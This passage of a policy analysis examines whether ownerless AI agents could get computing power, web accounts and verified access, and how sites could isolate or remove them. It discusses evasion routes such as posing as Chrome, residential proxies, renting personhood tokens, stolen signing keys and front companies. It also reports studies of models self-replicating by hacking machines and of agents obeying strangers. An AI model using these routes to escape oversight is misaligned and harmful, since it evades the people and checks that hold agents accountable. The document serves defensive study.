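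Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that accept cryptocurrency for access to language models. In *x402*, GPU-Bridge advertises computing that agents can buy without a credit card, arguing that agents have no identities or bank accounts of their own. This is a small vendor's sales pitch, so it is evidence that the service is on offer, but not that agents are buying it in quantity.

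Other routes to computing power grew out of cryptocurrency and depend little on whether websites welcome agents. Hu and Rong describe networks such as io.net and Render, which pool graphics processors from many owners and pay the owners in digital tokens. Phala's network can also run a program inside protected hardware, where even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. If these networks already sell an ownerless agent what it needs, a more agent-friendly conventional cloud company would only give it more choice and perhaps a better price.

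An agent might also steal computing power, which requires no account or payment. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models copied themselves in tests by breaking into other machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from replicating this way, with their numbers doubling every few days at the fastest. An agent that could do this would have little need for agent-friendly hosting.

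For an agent that must cover its own costs, the price of computing matters much more than the price of accounts. Qu and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, for one inexpensive model. Whether such an agent survives could easily depend on finding a host that charges half as much or doesn't require a bank card.

### Keeping the account

Tolerance of agents may matter most after sign-up. A site that forbids automation can close an account as soon as it notices a program is using it, even if the program has done nothing else wrong. If the site allows agents, it needs another reason to close the account, so an ownerless agent that delivers its work and pays its fees might keep its account for years.

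Longer-lasting accounts would save an agent very little on replacements. If each new account costs $2, making it last 200 days instead of 20 saves nine cents a day. But a seller with 200 days of good reviews can charge more and find customers more easily than one that starts again every three weeks, so an agent could go from loss to profit with almost no change in its costs.

Qu and colleagues write that many of the risks facing deployed agents come from platforms that suspend their accounts, limit their use or change the rules. They also point out that money doesn't protect an agent that depends on one host or one identity-checked account, because losing that host or account stops it. Protected hardware doesn't solve this. Deployers may be unable to shut down their Spore.fun agents on their own, but a marketplace could still close an account that one of those agents had opened.

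Services built for agents don't necessarily offer lasting accounts to ownerless agents. Cloudflare's temporary accounts disappear within an hour. An agent that signs up to AgentMail without a human contact can keep its mailbox, but if it loses the secret key, it can't regain access. A human contact could get a new key. This risk hardly matters over a few days, but an agent that runs for years is likely to lose its key eventually.

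A site that welcomes customers' assistants may still close an account when nobody can answer a question about it. How much easier this step becomes for an ownerless agent depends on whether the site has replaced its ban on automation with a rule about who is responsible, or with no rule at all.

### Can models complete the whole chain?

An ownerless agent needs to get through most of these steps, often more than once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the skills this requires. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

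The tasks were simplified versions of what an agent would face in the world, and the institute warned that passing them didn't guarantee success in real conditions. In the first RepliBench results, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 when it attempted the hardest versions.

GLM-5.2 and stronger models have since completed the whole replication process in tests Zhou and Freeman published in October 2026, though again in simplified conditions. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year if they improved at the usual rate.

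A review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It relies on two studies from 2025, one weakly in favour and one, RepliBench, weakly against, so its verdict on ability doesn't reflect the newer tests. It still usefully points out that neither study required a model to get resources, avoid detection and expand its computing power in one realistic sequence without human help.

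A model can be much less likely to complete a sequence of steps than any single step. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of ten independent steps, it would complete all ten about 0.6% of the time. The same multiplication applies when an agent must pass a series of website checks.

### A simple model of the pass rate

Suppose an agent passes as human on a share *e* of the checks it meets, so that sites recognise it as automated on the remaining 1 − *e*. If friendlier sites then let in a share *c* of the automation they recognise, its pass rate rises from *e* to

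*e* + (1 − *e*)*c*

If sites began letting in half of the automation they recognise, an agent whose disguise works on 80 checks out of 100 would pass 10 of the 20 it used to fail, raising its pass rate from 80% to 90%. An agent whose disguise works on only 10 checks out of 100 would pass 45 of the 90 it used to fail, raising its pass rate from 10% to 55%.

On a single check, the badly disguised agent gains much more. This illustrates the reply to the cover argument, that the better automation already passes as human, the less it gains from tolerance. But a gain of ten percentage points matters if the agent has to pass many checks in a row. With ten independent checks, the well-disguised agent's chance of passing them all rises from 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, to 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. The badly disguised agent's chance rises from practically zero to about 0.25%, so it still almost always fails despite its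 larger gain on each check.

The ten checks are probably not independent. Many sites buy bot detection from the same few companies, so a disguise that gets past one site's check may get past the other nine. Sites' policies on agents can also be correlated, because many sites accept their provider's default. The table shows the chance of passing all ten checks before and after sites become tolerant, with *c* = 0.5 throughout.

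| How the ten checks relate | Disguise works 80% of the time | Disguise works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 11% → 35% | about 0% → 0.25% |
| Shared detector, separate policies on agents | 80% → 80% | 10% → 10% |
| Separate detectors, shared policy on agents | 11% → 55% | about 0% → 50% |
| Shared detector and shared policy | 80% → 90% | 10% → 55% |
| All independent, three attempts at each check | 92% → 99% | about 0% → 38% |

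If the sites share a detector, the agent's disguise works on all of them or none. If it fails and each site sets its own policy, the agent needs all ten to be tolerant, which happens about once in a thousand times, so tolerance hardly helps. If the sites also share a policy, a single default can admit the agent to all ten. One large provider that changed its default could therefore help ownerless agents more than many small sites acting separately, even if the average level of tolerance were the same.

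The last row drops a different assumption, that one failure ends the attempt. An agent refused at sign-up can often try again or choose another site. Allowing three independent attempts at each check helps the badly disguised agent most, because the well-disguised one was already likely to succeed. In practice, repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a site that recognised the software once will probably recognise it again.

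The values of *e* and *c* used here are invented, and the real ones differ widely between barriers. *e* is already high for reading pages, and the fake GitHub accounts suggest that a strong model can also do well at some sign-up forms. *c* is zero at large banks that refuse every outside agent they recognise. An agent doesn't need a disguise where Cloudflare grants temporary accounts without asking who wants them, so *e* hardly matters there. A site that treated verified and anonymous agents differently would have a separate *c* for each.

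An agent may gain more from avoiding one hard check than from having all the easier ones relaxed. Suppose it faces ten checks. It passes nine of them 80% of the time each, and the tenth, a know-your-customer check for a bank account, 10% of the time. If the checks are independent and the agent gets one attempt at each, its chance of passing all ten is about 1.3%. If sites relax the nine easier checks with *c* = 0.5, so that the agent passes each 90% of the time, its chance rises to 3.9%. Even if it always passed those nine, its chance would be only 10%. If the nine checks stay as they were but the agent finds a seller that accepts x402, it no longer needs the bank account, and its chance rises to about 13%.

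## Would separate lanes for verified and anonymous agents isolate ownerless ones?

A website that can confirm who operates some agents can sort visitors into *lanes*, each with its own checks and permissions. For example, a shop might let verified agents fill a cart and pay, but let anonymous agents only read product pages. An ownerless agent that couldn't pass as verified could then only read those pages, and it might end up worse off than when the shop tried to refuse every program.

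### Why unsigned agents could become easier to refuse

The case for isolation starts from the same base rates as the cover argument but leads to the opposite conclusion. In the earlier example, refusing all 2,000 automated sign-up attempts was right only 49.5% of the time, because 1,010 of them came from honest customers' agents. If all but 100 of those honest agents sign their requests and the site admits the signed ones, 1,090 unsigned attempts remain. Of these, 990 are hostile, so refusing them all is right about 91% of the time.

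If an honest customer is still worth $20 and a hostile account still does $5 of damage, refusing only the unsigned attempts prevents $4,950 of damage and costs the site $2,000 in lost customers, a net gain of $2,950. With these figures, refusal becomes worthwhile once about three-quarters of the honest agents sign.

Refusals would also encourage operators to sign, because customers would complain if their agents kept failing. As more operators signed, a larger share of the remaining unsigned traffic would be hostile, which would give sites more reason to refuse it.

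Few agents sign their requests so far. If 97.7% of the honest agents in the example stayed unverified, as in Arkose's data, refusing unsigned attempts would be correct about 50% of the time, which is hardly better than refusing everything. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the feature experimental and tells sites to keep relying mainly on address checks. The argument that separate lanes would isolate ownerless agents therefore depends on wider signing, which might be a few years away.

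### The human lane

Even if every honest agent signed its requests, an ownerless agent could still avoid the anonymous lane. A site can put a visitor in that lane only if it recognises the visitor as automated. People's browsers don't sign requests either, so the site has to keep a third lane open for unsigned visitors who seem to be people. An ownerless agent with a residential proxy and a convincing browser would use that third lane.

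The human lane also contains plenty of legitimate software. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) groups together people, researchers, AI assistants and scrapers that use residential proxies, because each source makes few requests and the people behind it don't want to be identified. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand. A site that agrees has little reason to look for programs in the human lane, as long as those programs behave like customers.

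How well lanes isolate ownerless agents therefore depends on how sites treat agents that admit to being agents, and on how hard it is for an agent to pass as a person. There is now good evidence on the first, at least for ordinary pages.

### What happens to agents that give their names

*Cloaking* means showing one visitor a different page from the one others get at the same web address. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often popular sites do this to AI agents, and how often they refuse agents altogether. They started with the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026. After removing duplicates and domains that didn't reliably serve a page to Chrome, they had 4,705 sites.

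The researchers loaded each page 18 times within a minute or two, three times as Chrome and once under each of 15 other identities. Nearly all of these 15 visits came from the same address and had the same technical traits as the Chrome visits, differing only in the name in the User-Agent header. A refusal counted only if the site had served Chrome all three times, so an overloaded site would rarely have affected the results.

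| Name given | What normally uses it | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | A person's browser | 0.5% |
| An invented research bot | Nothing | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic's software, fetching a page for a user | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's software, fetching a page for a user | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| python-requests | Simple scripts | 23.1% |
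| GPTBot | OpenAI's crawler | 26.2% |

Cloaking was much rarer than refusal. About 5% of sites gave ChatGPT-User an altered page, and many of them altered it for the invented bot too. In the clearest case, a major news publisher gave AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored text, which people and Googlebot did not receive.

The same program was refused about 40 times as often when it called itself ChatGPT-User as when it called itself Firefox. Sites refused an invented bot name much less often than the well-known ones, because many seem to block names on a list. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9% refused the invented name. Among Akamai's customers, 45% refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the invented name.

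An unknown agent could read almost every site behind Cloudflare without pretending to be a browser, which is nearly the opposite of what isolation requires. But Cloudflare and Akamai together accounted for 75% of the refusals, so a change in either company's defaults could quickly close much of this gap.

All these visits came from the researchers' own computers, so every claim to be ChatGPT-User or Claude-User was false. To see how sites treat the real Claude-User, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation. Anthropic publishes the addresses its fetcher uses, so sites can verify it. The real fetcher received 77% of the pages. It declined to fetch another 14% because of the site's published rules or an opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%.

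Most of these sites apparently accepted Anthropic's agent but refused visitors that claimed to be it without proof. The comparison covers only one company's fetcher, which also ran different software from the imitation, so the address may not explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues expect signatures to help operators that can't afford their own block of addresses, but they didn't test signed requests, and nobody has yet shown that signing gets an unknown operator past these refusals.

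Checking addresses favours honest operators who can prove their agents' names over those who can't. Suppose a student builds an agent with a common automation tool and truthfully leaves the tool's name in the header. About a fifth of popular sites would refuse it, but many of those would accept it if the student changed the name to Chrome. For the AI names in the study, 61% of refusals on a university network and 69% on a home connection disappeared when the same program used Chrome's name instead. Most of the remaining refusals probably came from sites that check for a full browser, since about a tenth of sites refused the program whatever name it used.

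An ownerless agent has no reputation for honesty to protect, so it would call itself Chrome from the start and avoid any rule that blocks agents by name. Such a rule mainly affects honest agents, and it gives them a reason to pose as browsers too. Chen and colleagues point to an AI company that switched to a generic browser name, and Meta's Muse already looks like Chrome. As more honest agents move into the human lane, ownerless ones become harder to spot there.

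The study is weaker evidence about opening accounts because it left out login, shopping cart and search pages, where sites could be much stricter. Even on ordinary pages, businesses where an agent might trade were stricter. Among shops, 29% refused the AI companies' user-directed fetchers and 12% refused the invented bot, compared with 11.5% and 3.4% of software and documentation sites.

### How much stricter would the human lane have to be?

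The earlier formula for the pass rate, *e* + (1 − *e*)*c*, shows how the lanes interact. For an ownerless agent that can't get verified, *e* measures how well it passes as human, and *c* measures how open the anonymous lane is. The values below are again invented, and the last column assumes ten independent checks.

| Sites' policy | *e* | *c* | Passes one check | Passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
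| Refuse all recognised automation | 0.8 | 0 | 80% | 11% |
| Let in half of it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 90% | 35% |
| Separate lanes, human lane unchanged | 0.8 | 0.05 | 81% | 12% |
| Separate lanes, stricter human lane | 0.6 | 0.05 | 62% | 0.8% |
| Stricter human lane, half-open anonymous lane | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% | 11% |

If sites nearly close the anonymous lane but leave the human lane as it was, the agent passes 81% of checks, about the same as on a web that refused all automation. Separate lanes alone undo most of the harm done by tolerance, but they don't isolate a well-disguised agent. If sites also make the human lane strict enough that the agent's disguise works only 60% of the time, the agent's pass rate falls to 62%. Over ten checks, its chance of passing all ten falls from 11% to less than 1%.

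A small improvement would be enough to leave such an agent slightly worse off than before. If *e*′ is the share of checks it passes as human after the change, the agent loses out when

*e*′ < (*e* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With *e* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.05, that means any *e*′ below about 79%. With lanes, an agent that passes as human only 10% of the time would pass 14.5% of checks, slightly more than on a hostile web but far less than the 55% it would pass if sites let in half of all recognised automation. Lanes therefore help most against badly disguised agents, and mainly compared with a web where sites admit agents without checking who runs them.

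Separate lanes might allow somewhat stricter checks in the human lane without any new technology. The telecoms company that let an unidentified fleet of browsers log in to its customers' accounts did so because the fleet was probably a popular assistant. If all popular assistants signed their requests, that explanation would no longer apply to an unsigned fleet, and the company could challenge it. This works only if honest agents leave the human lane, and refusing agents that identify themselves encourages them to stay in it.

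Stricter bot detection would also turn away more people who use a private browser window or hide their IP address with a VPN. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes how these people already run into block pages and repeated puzzles.

The last row of the table shows how the gains could disappear. Some proposals would open the anonymous lane to honest operators who can't or don't want to identify themselves, and an ownerless agent could use it too. Under the scheme from Rescorla and Barnes, for example, a site couldn't block a particular bot or audit what it has done. Xu and Li suggest giving visitors a reading-comprehension question that is easy for language models and hard for simple scripts. Eight models answered 96.5% correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process). This could keep out a lot of junk from scripts, but an ownerless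 agent runs on a language model and would pass.

### Asking for a trusted device

A site could make the human lane much stricter by asking for something that software can't easily produce. One option is *device attestation*, in which a chip inside a phone or computer signs a statement that the device is genuine and runs approved software. Apple devices have been able to give websites this kind of evidence since 2022. Google is now testing a check in which the visitor scans a QR code with a phone. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* reports that Android phones need Google's Play services to complete it.

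An ownerless agent on a rented server has no phone to pass device attestation. But attestation shows only that a genuine device is present, and a program can control one. A $100 phone used for a year would add about 27 cents a day to the agent's costs. That might deter a spammer who needs thousands of phones, but not an agent that needs one. The agent would also need someone to buy the phone and keep it charged, which may be harder than covering the cost.

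Google's check doesn't yet force the agent to go to this trouble. Google calls it experimental and lets visitors who can't complete it choose a picture or sound puzzle instead. This option keeps the check fair to people without a suitable phone, but puzzles do little to stop current agents, so agents can easily avoid the check.

If sites dropped the alternatives, it would hurt people who don't use mainstream devices. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects that the check lets companies block people who run independent versions of Android, many of whom chose them to avoid trackers and ads. Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, collects similar complaints. GrapheneOS, which makes one of those versions, expects attestation to shut out competing hardware and operating systems over time. Small software developers could suffer too. Mozilla argues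 that an earlier Google plan, abandoned in 2023, could have made it virtually impossible to launch a new browser, because sites could have admitted only browsers on an approved list.

These critics have a strong case, because attestation would exclude some people and might only inconvenience a well-funded agent. Even Cloudflare, which sells bot protection, says the industry should stop if attestation from a few manufacturers becomes the only workable way to access the web.

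### Asking for something scarce

Browser makers are working on a less exclusive kind of evidence. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that it was not yet live at the end of July.

PACT relies on things that are hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. A company that knows a user has one of these gives the user's browser some tokens. When the user visits a new site, the browser trades a token for a credential from that site, or from a service that several sites share. The credential contains a hidden balance. The site can raise the balance after good behaviour and lower it after bad, but it learns only whether the balance is high enough, not who the user is. An AI agent could carry its user's credentials,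 or its operator could vouch for it.

Mozilla designed PACT to stop abuse on a scale that no person could manage. Someone who wants 10,000 accounts needs 10,000 subscriptions or phone numbers. An ownerless agent selling its work might need only one, and it would pay the same for a subscription as anyone else. If it delivers what it sells and makes few requests, its balance should rise like an honest customer's, so PACT could make the agent's position more secure.

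An agent that misbehaved at one site could lose its balance there, which would reduce its access at every site that shares the same service. Copying would also cost more if each copy needed its own subscription. So PACT would do more to slow the growth of a population of ownerless agents than to expose a single agent that avoids attention.

### Asking for proof of a person

The strictest option is *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that a person is behind a visitor, ideally without revealing who that person is. World, a private project, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million of them. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a system based on the digital identity wallets that European Union governments must offer by the end of 2026. This independent researcher's design exists only on paper, but it is unusually specific about what such a system could and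 couldn't stop.

In Porcelli's system, a person's wallet occasionally proves to an approved issuer that it holds government-issued identity data. The issuer then signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them, like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The browser spends one token to start a session at a website. The site can check the issuer's signature, which shows that a person vouched for the visitor but not who that person is. The issuer can't recognise the token, so it doesn't find out which sites the person visits. Crawlers and other declared machines sign their own requests and use a separate lane.

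An ownerless agent would have no tokens, and it couldn't get any by imitating a person's typing or mouse movements. If a site accepted only tokens, *e* would depend on whether the agent could find a person to sell it one, rather than on how well it acts human.

Renting a person's token may not be very difficult. Porcelli deliberately allows people to give tokens to programs, so that an assistant can browse for its user, and a site can't distinguish a rented token from a lent one. In Idena, an earlier system that verified people with tests they all took at the same time, some participants were paid for access to their accounts, and by May 2022, 23 parties controlled at least about 40% of all accounts. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for people, including tasks that involve getting around identity checks, at a median price of $25. If an agent could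 rent a month's access for that price, it would pay about 83 cents a day.

An agent that rented a token would still have no owner, because the seller wouldn't control it. Nobody can trace the token, so a victim couldn't find the seller either. By contrast, a bank account opened by a hired stranger has the stranger's name on it. Cloudflare says a system can have only two of three properties, which are being decentralised, anonymous and accountable, and it knows of no widely used system that makes the same visitor both anonymous and accountable. Isolating ownerless agents requires accountability, which a private proof of personhood is designed to avoid.

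The proof would still limit how many copies of an agent could use a site. If each person could appear on a site as only one visitor a month, an agent with 500 copies on the same marketplace would need 500 people willing to sell their proofs. A population that doubled every week would need twice as many sellers every week, which would probably raise the price. But today's wallets can't enforce this limit, because the issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and the user can delete the pseudonym and get a new one.

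Hu and Fangting also warn that personhood checks become weaker as agents learn to pass them. This is a serious concern for checks based on tests, as Idena's were. A government register should hold up better, because an agent would have to deceive an official or steal an identity to get onto it.

### People who have no proof to show

Porcelli concedes that the European system would exclude residents of other countries and anyone without a device that can run the wallet. It would also let governments stop a person from getting new tokens by cancelling their identity data, though existing tokens would work until they expired. A government that ran the issuer would know who was collecting tokens and how often, but not what they read.

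The base rates that make it worthwhile to refuse unsigned agents would also make it worthwhile to refuse people without proof of personhood. Suppose 10,000 people a month try to register on a site, 500 of them without proof, along with the same 990 hostile programs. If everyone else shows proof, about two-thirds of the visitors without it are hostile. With an honest customer still worth $20, the site gains by refusing the whole group, including the 500 people, once a hostile account does more than about $10 of damage.

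A site could offer unverified visitors another way in, as Google does with puzzles. Mozilla wants sites to let visitors without tokens solve a puzzle or create an ordinary account. But an ownerless agent would use the fallback too. If its disguise still works there 80% of the time, *e* stays at 0.8 however strict the main check is. A slower fallback, such as a staff review, would keep out more agents but cost the site money and make honest applicants wait.

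A site can reduce the harm by asking for proof of identity only where it matters most. A marketplace could let anyone browse and buy, for example, and ask only new sellers to prove who they are before they withdraw any earnings. In the earlier example of ten checks, the one hard check cut an agent's chance of passing them all from 13% to about 1.3%. To get the same result without it, sites would have to tighten all nine ordinary checks until the agent passed each only about 62% of the time, instead of 80%. The single check would not affect readers, buyers or the makers of small browsers. Honest sellers without documents would still lose their income from the marketplace, and an agent that could sell its work for cryptocurrency elsewhere would avoid the check.

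## Could an ownerless agent get into the verified lane, and could it be removed?

Separate lanes can isolate an ownerless agent only if it stays out of the verified one. When a site verifies an agent, it only confirms which company signed the request, and many of these companies let customers decide what the agent does. An ownerless agent could therefore send verified traffic by renting a hosted browser from one of them and steering it from a server elsewhere. The company could end the browser session, but the agent would still be ownerless because the company would have no control over its instructions, memory or money.

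### One name for every customer

Suppose an agent service signs for 10,000 customers, one of which is an ownerless agent. A shop sees all 10,000 under the same trusted name. If it can only admit or refuse the whole service, it can't refuse the ownerless agent without also refusing the honest customers. If an honest customer is worth $20 and a hostile one does $5 of damage, as before, the shop gains by refusing only when more than 80% of the service's customers are hostile. If the damage is $30, the threshold is 40%. One ownerless agent among 10,000 customers wouldn't change the shop's decision, especially if it pays for what it buys.

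The service itself has more reason to worry, because it could lose its verified status over a customer's behaviour. How hard it is to get into the verified lane therefore depends largely on how carefully these services choose and watch their customers.

### Signing up as a customer

An ownerless agent could most simply get in by opening an account with a legitimate agent service under a false or stolen identity. This would work only if the service's sign-up checks failed to catch it. Lee's three conditions for Cloudflare's signed agents don't mention checking customers' identities. A service that asks only for an email address and a payment would be much easier to deceive than one that runs a know-your-customer check.

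An agent in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise invented several people on GitHub, and OpenAI's escaped agents used exposed credentials to get into four accounts. A stolen login could work at an agent service too. Xu and Li point out that logging in shows that a visitor controls an account, and a program can do that with valid credentials. Human fraudsters also open false accounts in bulk. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using many fake accounts to stream computer-generated music. None of these cases involved a verified agent service, so they are evidence that the route is feasible, but not of how often anyone uses it.

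A service can keep detailed records of an agent that is its customer, including the sign-up details, payments, login addresses and pages the agent visited. However, the name on the account won't help trace the agent if it is made up, and will point to the victim if it is stolen. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that relying too heavily on agents' identifiers could lead to accusations against innocent users who lack the means to defend themselves.

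### Taking over someone else's agent

An ownerless agent could also persuade or trick another agent into working for it. This would work only if the other agent followed a stranger's instructions and its owner didn't notice the change.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from a laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts and machines. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Some agents obeyed people who didn't own them, and the researchers partly took over the systems. One researcher asked another person's agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its whole email set-up and lost access to its mail.

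This study is a poor guide to how vulnerable commercial agents are. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines and didn't follow the software's security recommendations. They were looking for failures, not measuring how often failures occur, and newer models may resist better. The attackers were also people, not AI agents. Still, the agents could rewrite their own instruction files during a conversation, so a successful attack could have lasting effects.

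The owner of a stolen agent can still switch it off. The owner may notice unfamiliar messages or a larger bill, and may be able to tell from the agent's logs when a stranger began giving it orders. But anyone tracing the stolen agent's activity would reach its owner first, and the ownerless agent controlling it may be much harder to find.

### Obtaining an operator's signing key

If a well-known company failed to protect its signing key, an ownerless agent could use the stolen key to sign requests as that company without being its customer. The use of exposed credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion is indirect evidence that such a theft is plausible, but a company may guard a signing key much more carefully than users guard their passwords.

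Deleting the key from the company's directory doesn't stop a thief at once, because sites store copies of it. Meunier and Major say that short signature lifetimes are the only faster remedy, which seems too optimistic about theft. Short lifetimes limit the reuse of a copied signature, but a thief with the key can make new ones.

If nobody noticed the theft, the thief could keep using the key until the company replaced it. The sample key in Meunier and Major's draft is valid for 30 days, so routine replacement would eventually end the thief's access.

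The trace is requests that the company never sent. Each site has a record of only the requests it received, and the company has the records that would expose the false ones, so somebody has to compare the two sets of records. A site could also notice that the requests came from addresses the company doesn't use. For this reason, Taylor (2026), in *Web Bot Auth*, recommends that signed agents still go through ordinary bot detection. The advice is sensible, though Taylor works for Prosopo, which sells bot detection.

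### Registering as an operator through a front

An ownerless agent could invent an operator instead of borrowing the name of a real one. It could set up a company in a hired person's name, or just a convincing website, and apply for a place on a list of trusted operators. It would get on the list only if the organisation that maintains it accepted the front as genuine.

The front could give any description of itself, but Guerreiro and colleagues say sites must not treat the claims on an agent's card as verified behaviour. *AI Identity* (2026) identifies the same weakness in A2A, Google's system for agents to find and contact each other, where a malicious operator can publish any card. Sites rely on whoever vets the list for protection. Guerreiro, Meunier and Kirazci (2025), in *Registry*, summarise the arrangement as "Clients trust the maintainer."

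That trust can be misplaced. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. They also cite evidence that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Businesses that would otherwise look suspicious can be the most attracted to a certificate. A list of agents could go wrong in the same way if its operator earned money from applicants and rarely checked them.

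A front leaves behind a domain, hosting bills, an application and perhaps company records. A site also sees only the ownerless agent's activity under the front's name, so it can block that name without losing anyone else's business.

The person behind a front might count as the agent's owner if they can stop it. If they only signed papers for a fee and have no access to the software, the agent still has no owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents act through registered legal entities, so that an investigator could trace a signature to the entity and the person behind it. A hired signatory could meet the formal requirements of such a system without being able to control the agent.

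### How removal would work

*IDs for AI Systems* describes an agent that recommends films and products until it malfunctions and starts spamming forums. The affected services block it and notify the company that runs it. After several reports about the same agent, the company investigates and may shut it down.

| Step | Agent using a verified service | Agent posing as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A site sees harmful behaviour | A site sees harmful behaviour or signs of a disguise |
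| Reporting | The site contacts the operator | The site may have nobody useful to contact |
| Finding the account | The operator searches its own records | The site can find only the account on its own system |
| Cutting off access | The operator suspends the customer across all sites | The site closes one account |
| Preventing a return | The operator watches for the same payment or login details | The site watches for the same device or behaviour |

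In the forum example, the agent carries its own identifier. If a site had only a service's signature, it would have to send the operator the time and address of each suspicious request so that the operator could look for the customer who made them. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. Such records would make the search much easier if the operator kept them.

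The site also needs somewhere to send its report. The draft card from Guerreiro and colleagues includes a contact address, but operators don't have to fill it in. And an operator that receives a report can ignore it, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The site can then block the whole service, including the service's honest customers, or complain to whoever verified it. The October draft describes an optional notice that the list's maintainer could send to sites if it removes the service. Sites that don't receive notices would learn of the removal when they next checked the list.

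Taking a front's website offline wouldn't immediately invalidate its key. Meunier and Major tell sites to keep a stored key when they can't reach the directory, so that a brief outage doesn't cut off an honest operator everywhere. The front could also start again at another address. Their protocol isn't designed to prevent this, but the front would have to earn its place on a list again.

Suspension needs safeguards, since a competitor or an angry user could file a false report. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends temporary suspension before a full review when the danger is immediate and severe. In disputed cases, it recommends notice, a chance to fix the problem and an appeal for the agent's side. These steps are fair to honest customers, but they could give an ownerless agent time to open another account. An operator could limit this risk by suspending payments and messages during the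 review and asking for proof of identity before restoring the account.

Whether the operator keeps a suspended account's records also matters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates suspending or retiring an agent from deleting its record, so that the evidence is kept. An operator that deleted everything would stop one account but might lose the payment details that linked it to ten others.

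A service that runs the whole agent can stop it. If the service provides only the browser, a suspended agent keeps running elsewhere and can look for another service. Linking an agent's identifier to those of its copies would help, but Chan and colleagues note that users can defeat this by manually copying one session's contents into a new one. An ownerless agent could copy its memory into a new session in the same way.

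Removal also has legal limits when an agent has an owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the person an agent represented may still have to honour a deal it made after its authority was withdrawn, if the shop acted in good faith and hadn't heard about the withdrawal. The owner of a hijacked agent therefore has good reason to tell the agent's trading partners about the withdrawal quickly. If the agent has no owner, there is nobody to hold to the deal, so the shop bears the loss.

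A single site can more easily remove an agent that poses as a person, because it can close the account without waiting for anyone else. But other sites may not learn what happened. Tracing the agent without a name to identify it can also take a long time, as it did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Tying an agent to an accountable person

Several research proposals would let a site report more than the name of a service. Chan, Wei and colleagues call one *identity binding*, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate. The site wouldn't have to see the person's name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when a victim or an investigator had a good reason to ask.

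*Agent identifiers* would distinguish one running agent from another, even if both used the same service. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest attaching information to each identifier, such as the agent's past incidents and the identifiers of any agents it created. A site could then refuse one agent and keep serving the rest, so an agent would lose much of the protection it gets from sharing a service's name with others.

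*Authenticated delegation* goes further by recording who authorised the agent and what it may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build it from three digital tokens:

1. A company that already manages the user's login issues a token about the user.
2. A second token describes the agent.
3. The user signs a third token that refers to the other two, sets limits on what the agent may do and gives an expiry date or a way to withdraw permission.

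A travel site could check all three before letting the agent buy a ticket. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents now often impersonate their users, so a site can't tell agent from user. With explicit delegation, the site receives one token that identifies both.

Payment companies are building narrower versions. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which a user's signed permission applies to a particular transaction. The paper also proposes checking before each transaction that the agent's authority is still current, then issuing a single-use credential. A thief would gain much less from one of these credentials than from a service's signing key.

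These systems are only as reliable as their evidence of who the user is. South and colleagues would allow the user's identity to rest on an email account, as many apps do today. But an ownerless agent can open an email account by itself, so it could act as its own user and sign its own permission. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents state whom they represent, but the user in its example is "anonymous". A token from a bank that had checked the customer's documents would be much better evidence that somebody is responsible for the agent.

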